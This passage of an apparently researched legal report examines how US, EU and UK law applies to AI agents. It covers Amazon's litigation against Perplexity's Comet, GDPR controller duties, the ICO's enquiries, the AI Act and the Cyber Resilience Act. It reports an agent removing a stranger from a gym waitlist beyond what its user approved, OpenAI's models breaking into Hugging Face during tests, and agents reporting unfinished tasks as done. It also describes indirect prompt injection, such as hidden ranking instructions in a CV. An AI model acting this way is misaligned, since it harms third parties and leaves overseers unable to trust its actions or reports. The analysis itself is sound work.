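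Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the lower court, and Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, the latest reported step. The complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. That could be a serious problem for Perplexity, because the August ruling depended on what those servers did.

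### Why it matters where the agent runs

The judges deliberately kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing the platform.

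Many agents work differently from Comet. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, so the user's machine does not contact the shop. If the travel company's start-up ran its agent on its own servers, those servers would log in to the hotel platform. Once the platform had told the start-up to stop, the start-up would be in much the same position as Power. The same agent might be lawful on an employee's laptop, even though it would make the same bookings in the same account.

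Wu considers this a poor basis for a rule and proposes asking whose task the agent was carrying out. Courts would presume that an agent working on a user's task has the user's authorisation, wherever the agent runs. The presumption would end if the provider used the session for its own purposes, for instance to collect prices for another product. Wu takes the idea from agency law, the rules on people who act for others, under which delegated authority extends only as far as its purpose. On this view, Amazon's objection to Comet resembles the police department's policy in *Van Buren*, because it restricts how customers use access they already have.

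The platform never sees the user's instruction, so it may struggle to prove that an agent went beyond it. Wu replies that the platform can examine the agent's requests and obtain the provider's records in a lawsuit. A harder objection to answer is that an agent can serve someone else's interests while serving the user's. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that the user, model developers, hosts and providers all influence what an agent does, so its loyalty is divided from the start. For example, a shopping agent that favoured retailers who paid its provider would serve both the customer and the provider with the same purchase.

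Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks the August ruling invites courts to examine exactly what each provider does. He expects this to produce inconsistent outcomes and high legal costs.

### Whether the user meant the intrusion

If the user is the one who enters, the user's intentions matter more. The Australian gym-booking case is a good test of this because the user, Andrew, had asked for something ordinary. He was running OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude model, according to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cybersecurity response team. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* recounts that the agent first told Andrew it had found a way around the gym's limit on advance bookings. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent then removed the person in first place and described this as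 a test.

It is unclear whether the agent broke in. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says only that the agent "allegedly hacked" the system. An American court applying *Van Buren* might find that there was no access barrier to bypass, or it might decide that a login identifying each customer implicitly limits them to their own bookings, even if the programmer forgot to enforce that limit.

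The first request was innocent. The second is less clear, because Andrew then knew that the agent had got round one of the gym's limits. But he had only asked whether something was possible, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) states that he did not explicitly approve the removal. These facts would make it difficult to prove that he intended to enter the system unlawfully or cancel a stranger's place. *The Secret Agent*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, notes that an agent has no legal personality, so the law must attribute its acts to a person. If a crime requires intent, there may therefore be nobody to convict. In the model developers' security tests, by contrast, somebody had told the models to hack something.

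A user can still become responsible after the agent acts. Under the American doctrine of ratification, a person who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it, according to the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A user who kept the place after learning that the agent had removed a stranger would have a weaker defence than one who told the gym at once.

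Intent is easier to find in the travel company's leak, because the attacker meant to take the records. If an agent is only a tool, a court could treat the attacker who steered it as the person who accessed the customer database. The Ninth Circuit, however, did not consider hijacked agents.

### How platform terms reach the user

The judges confirmed in a footnote that the August ruling does not stop platforms from enforcing their terms of use. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* reported that Amazon's terms prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" and any use of account information for a third party's benefit. Amazon wrote to Perplexity, but it was the customers who had accepted these terms.

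In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent it to the store saw a pop-up stating that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was thus treating the agent's visit as a breach of contract by the customer. Its terms allow it to close the account of a customer who uses an agent this way, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had closed the account of anyone using Comet's assistant. A shop that closes customers' accounts risks losing sales. The travel company would face a greater risk with a hotel platform, since losing its account could leave it unable to change its customers' bookings.

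Platforms can also sue agent providers without relying on the hacking law. Ropes & Gray list breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property, here a server). They advise platforms to address AI agents explicitly in their terms. A contract requires agreement, though, and an agent may click "I accept" on a page its user never sees. Frankfurt Kurnit consider it unsettled whether that user has had proper notice of the terms. Goldman worries that if websites can create enforceable barriers this way, people will incur serious liability by accident, because nobody checks for permission before visiting each site.

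European law separates terms of use from hacking more clearly. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right that gets past a security measure. Under its preamble, breaking a site's terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. In Britain, unauthorised access is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if the accused knows it is unauthorised, and consent must come from someone entitled to control access. A direct refusal from the platform would therefore be important evidence in a British case, much as it was in *Power Ventures*.

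### Security and competition

Amazon argues publicly that agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. In its letter to Perplexity, it said customers had trouble returning products bought through accounts that Perplexity managed.

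The gym case supports the security argument, because a platform that cannot recognise agents will find it harder to stop them from probing its systems. ASD warns online services that agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon on appeal.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity says users have a right to choose their own AI and has accused Amazon of trying to keep customers from escaping its "pervasive advertising". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Before the appeal ruling, Frankfurt Kurnit warned that the lower court's approach gave platforms a veto over the tools people use with their own accounts, which platforms could use to protect advertising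 revenue as well as security. Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other retailers' websites.

Security is a good reason to make agents identify themselves and to block those that misbehave, but a much weaker reason to exclude all competitors' agents regardless of how they behave. Once agents identify themselves, a platform can do either, so Perplexity has a commercial reason to resist even a reasonable request to identify its agent. Signed requests would make an agent's identity harder to fake, but Perplexity would still have that reason to resist.

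Some companies avoid the conflict by agreeing on terms in advance. Shopify lets agents find products and pay through its own systems, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have published a protocol that shops can use to sell to agents. These arrangements work for shops that want agents as customers. Amazon, by contrast, asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and began the block after Meta declined.

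## What does European and British data protection law require when an agent handles personal data?

The travel company owes duties to the people whose data its agent handles, whether or not a hotel platform admits the agent. Most of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies to almost anything software does with personal data, including reading a name in an email. A company established in the EU owes the same duties wherever its customers live. Because the travel company is based in Dublin, the GDPR protects all 4,000 of its customers, including the 1,000 in California. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The two laws are still close on the duties described here, apart from the limits on automated decisions. If the travel company markets trips to people in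 Britain, it has to follow both.

### Controllers, processors and companies that are neither

The travel company is the controller, because it decided to collect passport numbers and to let an agent handle bookings. The agent can't be a controller or a processor, because Article 4 reserves those roles for people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. Responsibility for the agent's use of data therefore has to fall on one of them.

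The start-up's role depends on where the agent runs. If the start-up hosts the agent and customer data passes through its servers, the start-up is a processor. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), reaches the same conclusion about agents that another company supplies as a service. If the start-up only sells software that the travel company runs on its own machines, and never sees the data, the start-up is neither controller nor processor and has no GDPR duties for that data.

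The model developer's position depends on the same question. If the start-up sends prompts containing customers' emails and records to the developer's servers, the developer becomes a sub-processor. Article 28 allows this only with the travel company's written authorisation. The start-up must pass its own data protection obligations on to the developer by contract, and it is liable to the travel company if the developer fails to meet them. If the start-up runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never receives the data. The developer is a controller for any personal data it collected to train the model, but that is separate processing.

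If the start-up used customers' emails to improve its own product, it would become a controller for that use. The AEPD accepts that such reuse can be lawful, but expects the original controller to watch for it. The start-up could also become a controller in a less obvious way, through the agent's default settings. In its Guidelines 07/2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reserves for the controller choices such as which data to use, how long to keep it and who may receive it. A processor may choose technical details such as the software. If the default settings fix how long the agent's memory keeps a customer's details, and the travel company can't change that period, the start-up has made one of the controller's choices.

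The Board accepts standard products if the customer gets a detailed description and actively approves it. This condition is hard to meet for an agent that picks its sources as it works, because nobody can describe them all in advance.

In the travel company's leak, the attacker becomes the controller of the stolen copy because the attacker decides what to do with it. The travel company remains the controller of its own database and is responsible for how it was protected. The definitions fit less well when an agent acts without instructions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no person had decided to process any personal data on those servers. A regulator would probably say that OpenAI was responsible for the consequences because it chose the purpose of the test and the means of running it. That seems the better reading, but it stretches a definition that depends on someone having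 made a decision.

### A private person's agent at home

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and the UK version has the same exemption. Someone whose agent sorts family photographs or answers friends' emails therefore has no duties as a controller. The law's preamble gives correspondence and address books as examples, and excludes from the exemption anything connected with a professional or commercial activity. An employee who connects the same agent to a work mailbox is outside the exemption, and the employer, as controller of that mailbox, may be responsible for what the agent does with the data even if it did not know the agent was being used.

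The Court of Justice of the EU reads the household exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public website (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). A court could well treat an agent's Moltbook posts about its owner's friends like the volunteer's website, even if the owner never told the agent to mention them. Neither case involved an agent, though, and the AEPD leaves household use out of its guide, noting only that it may also raise compliance questions.

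A company that hosts an agent handles data about everyone who writes to its users, and the GDPR applies to the company even when those users are exempt. But if someone runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model on a laptop at home, there may be no such company. If that agent leaks a friend's medical information and the owner is exempt, the friend may have nobody to pursue under the GDPR.

### Purposes and the amount of data

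Article 5 requires a controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. The travel company collected passport numbers so that airlines could issue tickets. "Handling the email" is too vague to be a specified purpose, and the AEPD points out that using an agent is not a purpose either. If the agent does only what a booking clerk did before, with the same data, the company needs no new legal basis. For anything more, it needs one under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customers' interests do not override.

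An agent makes it harder to keep personal data to its original purpose because it chooses its own steps. Suppose an employee asks it to fill the last seats on a coach tour. The agent searches old emails, finds people who once asked for kosher meals or a wheelchair, and sends them offers chosen to suit them. Nobody at the company decided to reuse those messages for marketing. The agent has also inferred religion and health, which are among the special categories of data that Article 9 protects more strictly. The ICO's January report lists both dangers, along with the temptation to define purposes so broadly that a general-purpose agent can do anything. The ICO advises specifying a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, as quoted by NAVEX, a compliance software company.

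The data must also be "limited to what is necessary". The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. The travel company's agent did the equivalent of downloading the list. The security agencies can only recommend least privilege, but European law already requires something close to it for personal data.

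Over time, memory can lead an agent to use more personal data than it needs. An agent that stores old complaints to help it answer new ones may use one customer's details every time it deals with another's complaint. The company has to ask whether the agent needs to remember who complained, or only what went wrong and how staff fixed it. Agents can also reduce data collection. The AEPD observes that when an agent visits a travel site for an employee, the site has less chance to profile the employee through cookies.

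### Telling people what happens to their data

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to tell people how it uses their data and who receives it, normally in a privacy notice. An agent may choose a recipient, such as a hotel search service, in the middle of a task, so a notice written beforehand can't name it.

The notice may list categories of recipients instead of names. However, the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a person who asks for access to their own data can demand the recipients' actual identities, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is excessive. The travel company could answer such a request only if it had logged every service that received the data. The AEPD adds that where an agent sends personal data to another company's model, the controller must inform everyone whose data the agent sends, including the employees who use it. Logs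 are personal data too, so an access request may extend to the instructions that an employee typed.

### Design, security and impact assessment

Under Article 25, a controller must build data protection into a system from the design stage and ensure that, by default, the system uses only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The ICO's main finding in January was that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. Its examples of poor design include agents connected to databases they don't need for their tasks, and agents that their operators cannot monitor or stop. Even if the travel company's agent needs the customer database for bookings, it did not need it to read a supplier's email, and Article 25 applies the necessity test to each purpose separately.

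Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm. It binds processors as well as controllers, so the start-up would also have to answer for its own security. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case brought after hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a leak does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. It also held that the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate.

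The travel company would find that difficult, because hidden instructions were a well-known attack, the security agencies had advised against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and a list of approved destinations would have cost little. The AEPD also describes a "rule of 2", which it presents as a minimum. Without supervision, an agent should do no more than two of three things: read input that may be hostile, access sensitive information, and act automatically. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers any automatic action, so it would also apply to an agent that cancels bookings on an attacker's orders. The AEPD's guide does not bind Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which would supervise the travel company, but both authorities apply the same regulation.

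Breaches of Article 32 carry fines of up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For the travel company, 2% is 1.2 million euros, so the maximum is 10 million. Fines must be proportionate, and a fine near the maximum would be surprising for a company of this size. Reporting the leak and compensating customers are separate obligations.

A controller must also carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 before starting any processing that is likely to be high-risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. Article 35 specifically mentions new technologies, and an agent that reads strangers' emails while holding passport numbers very probably requires an assessment. It is less clear what the company would write in the assessment, because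 the agent may take different steps each time it receives the same request. Like a security certificate, the assessment can go out of date when the developer replaces the model. The AEPD expects organisations to repeat their risk management whenever they add an agent to existing processing.

If the assessment finds a high risk that the company can't reduce, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. No developer has a fully reliable defence against hidden instructions, so an honest assessment of an agent with this much access could well find such a risk. Most companies would presumably rather reduce the agent's access than consult the regulator.

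### Decisions taken without a person

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

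Article 22 has little bearing on the leak, because transferring the passport numbers was not a decision about the customers. The AEPD treats an agent's power to send emails or files as a risk to confidentiality, and recommends making some of an agent's actions reversible. Article 22 would clearly apply to an agent that rejected job applicants by itself. Refusing a small refund would probably not be serious enough, but cancelling a family's only flight home might be. The AEPD's guide relies on earlier EU guidance, under which the test is whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

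Agents make it harder to tell which step is the decision. One agent may summarise a complaint, another may score how credible it is, and an employee may then click to confirm a refusal. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in its own right where lenders relied on it heavily. A court could treat an agent's recommendation the same way if staff almost always accept it. Errors can also spread through several decisions before anyone spots them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, discussed this in a podcast mentioned in Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*.

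In Britain, the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which are more permissive. A company may let software make significant decisions on most legal bases if it informs the person, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When an agent stops for approval, an employee who confirms forty refusals an hour without reading them may not count as meaningfully involved. The ICO is revising its guidance on automated decisions to match the new law.

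### The ICO's enquiries and call for evidence

The ICO called its January report early thoughts. It used four scenarios to explore how organisations might adopt agents over the next two to five years. In May the ICO (2026) told ministers that its plans for the coming year included dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI.

The ICO became more pointed after models had entered real companies' systems during tests. On October 8 it announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). This is hardly controversial as law, since an agent cannot be a controller and some organisation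 has to be. Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that the ICO had not found anybody in breach.

On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on November 20. The 37-page document has six themes (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). For each theme, the ICO sets out the difficulty, its expectations and the evidence it wants. Rijo counted 30 requests for evidence (2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

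| Theme | Requests | Example of what the ICO wants to see | Main legal duty behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Tamper-evident logs that record which agent took each action | Security suited to the risk (Article 32) |
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries after a task showing what the agent did and whose data it used | Informing people and giving them access (Articles 12 to 15) |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers so that they can settle who is controller and who is processor | Demonstrating compliance, and contracts with processors (Articles 5, 24 and 28) |
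| Automated decisions | 5 | How logging supports decisions made in several stages | Safeguards for significant decisions (Articles 22A to 22D) |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real assessments of whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one | Fair use for specified purposes (Article 5) |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How companies weigh their interests against people's when training models that direct other agents | A legal basis for each use (Article 6) |

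The duties in the last column are binding now. The logs and summaries are ways of meeting them, but the law does not prescribe any particular one. The ICO's documents distinguish legal requirements ("must") from what the ICO expects unless an organisation has a good reason to comply another way ("should") and from options ("could"). A company without tamper-evident logs is therefore not automatically in breach, but it may struggle to show that its security was adequate, which the law does require.

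The security list also includes session isolation, which means that an agent keeps each user's data separate. This would matter if the start-up served several travel companies from the same system, because an agent that remembered one company's customers while working for another would leak data even without an attacker.

The ICO's request about what developers tell deployers matters for controllership because the travel company cannot assign the roles correctly unless the start-up explains where the prompts go and who keeps them. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from November 13, adds that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by handing work to an agent, and that it needs evidence about its suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, not just contractual assurances. The report concerns advertisers, but the duties it applies are general, so a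 clause in which the start-up promised to comply with the GDPR would not be enough for the travel company either.

The responses will inform guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Breaking a code is not in itself illegal, but Rijo notes that the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. Until the guidance and code are published, companies have to work from the legislation, the ICO's existing guidance on AI and the expectations in the call.

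### Whether the existing law is enough

The ICO's central finding on advertising was that agents "don't create a new set of data protection requirements". The travel company's leak supports this, because a regulator could deal with it under purpose limitation, minimisation and Articles 25 and 32 without any rule written for agents. Broad terms such as "necessary" and "appropriate to the risk" can cover attacks that nobody had thought of when the GDPR became law.

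The ICO accepts that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). This admission concerns only how companies train models. One unsolved problem is how to remove a person's details from a model that has already learned from them (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The travel company can restrict its agent's access to passport numbers without solving that problem.

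The ICO acknowledges that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" posed by agents, and that these also need technical and organisational solutions. The British government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* similarly accepts that AI more broadly may test how the rules are interpreted and applied in practice. Neither statement identifies a gap in the law, and the ICO's 30 questions about how companies cope may be routine regulatory work. But in an additional survey question, the ICO asks whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or prevented companies' use of agents, so it evidently thinks the uncertainty may be having that effect.

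The more serious weakness is that Article 25 requires data protection by design from the travel company, which bought a finished product and probably can't redesign it. The start-up could redesign it, but Article 25 does not bind the start-up because it is a processor, and the GDPR's preamble says only that makers of products should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account. The law influences the start-up mainly through its customers, who may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. A large bank can insist on those guarantees, but a travel company with revenue of 60 million euros will often have to accept the agent as offered or not buy it.

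## What do EU product and cybersecurity laws require of an agent's maker?

EU product law binds makers such as the start-up directly, unlike the GDPR's rule on data protection by design. The maker of a toy or a lift has to meet legal requirements before selling it, and two recent regulations extend this approach to software. The AI Act bases a maker's duties on what its AI system is for. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most software that companies sell as a product, whatever its purpose.

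### How the AI Act sorts agents by use

The AI Act bans a few uses, including harmful manipulation, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An agent can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under other EU law. An agent that suggests diagnoses to doctors may meet this test. An agent can also be high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and other essential services, policing, migration and the courts.

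Booking travel is not on the list, so the start-up has only light duties under the Act. It must design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the European Commission's guidance on this duty gives agents as an example. Nannini and colleagues think the duty covers people other than the user, such as a hotel clerk who receives the agent's email. With some exceptions, the start-up must also put a machine-readable mark on text that the agent generates, but none of these duties would have prevented the passport numbers from leaking.

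Suppose an employee now asks the same agent to read the job applications in the mailbox and rank the candidates. This use is high-risk because employment is on the list, even though nobody has changed the software. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Under the draft, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft extends to agents coordinating linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. A company would therefore find it hard to avoid the rules by having one agent read the applications and another rank the candidates.

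If the travel company put the agent to this new use, it would become the agent's provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, would then require the original provider, the start-up, to give the travel company technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the start-up would not have to provide any of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The travel company would then be responsible for a system it cannot inspect, so it would do better not to use the agent for job applications.

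Makers of general-purpose agents have a harder choice, because they cannot predict what customers will do with them. Nannini and colleagues advise these makers either to exclude sensitive uses in both the contract and the software, or to build to the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. The researchers doubt that a general disclaimer would satisfy a regulator if the agent's tools made a high-risk use easy.

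### What a high-risk agent must have

A company that sells an agent for recruitment must manage the agent's risks throughout its life (Article 9). The company must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. For example, the agent might discriminate against older applicants, or an applicant might hide the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV.

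The agent must also record events automatically (Article 12), in enough detail for someone to trace what it did. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and conclude that the records must show the actual state of the connected systems as well as the agent's account of its work.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the agent so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, and intervene or stop it. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risk, the agent's autonomy and the setting, so the Act doesn't require approval for every step. Checking afterwards may be enough when the agent drafts a shortlist, but it is of little use when the agent has already sent 300 rejection letters. Nannini and colleagues relay a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures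 that no overseer could have prevented.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves, which fairly describes indirect prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may ignore it. An agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but cannot send or delete them. On this reading, Article 15 makes the security agencies' advice on least privilege a legal duty. The Article does not mention least privilege, but the reading is persuasive because training has not made any model reliably immune to hidden instructions.

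Before selling the agent, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, prepare technical documentation and register it in an EU database. The provider does the assessment itself for most uses in Annex III, with certain biometric systems as the main exception. The provider must also run a quality management system and monitor the agent after the sale.

The deployer has narrower duties under Article 26. A travel company that bought a purpose-built recruitment agent would have to follow the agent's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell staff and applicants about it. The Act places most of the design duties on the company that can change the design, which data protection law largely fails to do.

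Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, tools or services inside it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Nannini and colleagues point out that the arrangement depends on the parties knowing each other in advance. An agent that finds a new tool in an online directory halfway through a task has no agreement with the tool's operator, and the Act gives the provider no way to make that operator cooperate.

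### The model developer's duties

The developer of a general-purpose model has separate duties, regardless of what customers build with it. It must document the model, explain its capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". A start-up that downloads an exempt model may therefore have less information about it than one that pays to use a commercial model.

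The Act presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in placing it in this group, and that its developer must consider how agents will use it. These duties should make the underlying models safer, but they give the developer no control over a start-up that connects a well-tested model to every record a company holds.

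A start-up that retrains a rented model can become a model provider too. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, this happens if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few start-ups will come near that when they adapt a leading model.

The division between model and agent also affects who supervises them. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company or corporate group developed both the agent and its model. ChatGPT Agent fits that description. National authorities normally supervise an agent built on another firm's model. For the travel company's agent, the AI Office would therefore check the underlying model, and a national authority would check the agent.

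### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. Standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July the European Union postponed both dates.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | AI Act: most bans |
| August 2, 2025 | AI Act: duties on developers of general-purpose models |
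| August 2, 2026 | AI Act: transparency duties and most enforcement powers |
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duties to report security problems |
| December 2, 2026 | AI Act: marking of generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining requirements |
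| August 2, 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Agents already on the market when the high-risk rules start will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one copy before then is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15. If its maker intends public authorities to use it, however, it must comply by August 2, 2030. Agents change often, so many will lose the exemption, but the Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

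### Which agents are products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", including software on its own, that are on the EU market and connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. A coding agent that programmers install on their computers clearly qualifies. Nannini and colleagues think an agent available only as a web service may not, because the customer receives no product.

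A cloud service can still come under the law as part of a product. If a company sells an app and one of the app's functions depends on the company's own servers, the law treats the work those servers do as part of the app. It is less clear whether this also applies to a rented model that another company developed and runs.

From December 2027, makers must assess their products' security risks, protect data from unauthorised access, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and fix weaknesses through updates during a support period, normally of at least five years. They must also supply products with secure default settings, unless they have agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. An email agent with secure defaults might start without access to the customer database and be able to send data only to approved addresses. These settings would stay in place unless the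 customer chose to relax them.

A maker may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Indirect prompt injection is a well-known weakness of agents and has no complete remedy, so a strict reading of the rule would keep almost all agents off the market. A regulator is more likely to ask whether the maker has reduced the danger to a level appropriate to the risk, because the law ties its requirements to the maker's risk assessment. Limiting the agent to narrow permissions would then be good evidence of compliance.

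The full rules apply to open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an agent for free has no duties. Lighter rules apply to "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but it can't be fined. The foundation that looks after OpenClaw appears to be a steward, although its status would depend on how it operates. Microsoft sells a product built on OpenClaw, so it would have a manufacturer's full duties for that product, including checking the open-source parts with due care.

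### Cloud services and NIS2

The NIS2 Directive regulates organisations instead of products. It requires them to manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from their suppliers, and to report serious incidents. It covers sectors such as energy, transport, banking, health and digital infrastructure, and generally only companies with at least 50 staff, or with revenue and assets both above 10 million euros. It covers airlines but not travel agencies, so the Dublin company is probably exempt unless its website is also an online marketplace where other traders sell to consumers.

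The list also covers cloud providers, including those that supply software over the internet. A large company that hosts agents may therefore have NIS2 duties even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to its service. A small host usually has no duties under either law, but a hospital or energy company that buys from it has to consider its suppliers' security and will probably put requirements in the contract.

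### Harmonised standards and their gaps

Both regulations state their goals in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of security. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these goals into specifications that a maker can test against. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a maker that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, though an authority can still rebut that presumption. A maker may also comply in some other way, but then it has to make its own case that it meets the requirements.

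Several draft standards for the AI Act matter to agents. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers access control and attacks specific to AI. prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18228 covers risk management. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the most advanced in early 2026 and had completed its public consultation in January. The standards bodies aimed to finish the work by the end of the year. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still listed publication of the standards as a future step.

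Most of the draft standards are confidential, so Nannini and colleagues infer much of what the standards must contain from the AI Act itself. This makes their account weaker evidence of the actual wording. They expect gaps where agents delegate to other agents, keep memories between sessions or find new tools while working. They also quote a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

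ISO/IEC 42001, a popular international standard for managing AI, creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard covers risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers harm to people outside the organisation. A private certificate such as AIUC-1 may reassure a buyer, but it also has no special status in EU law.

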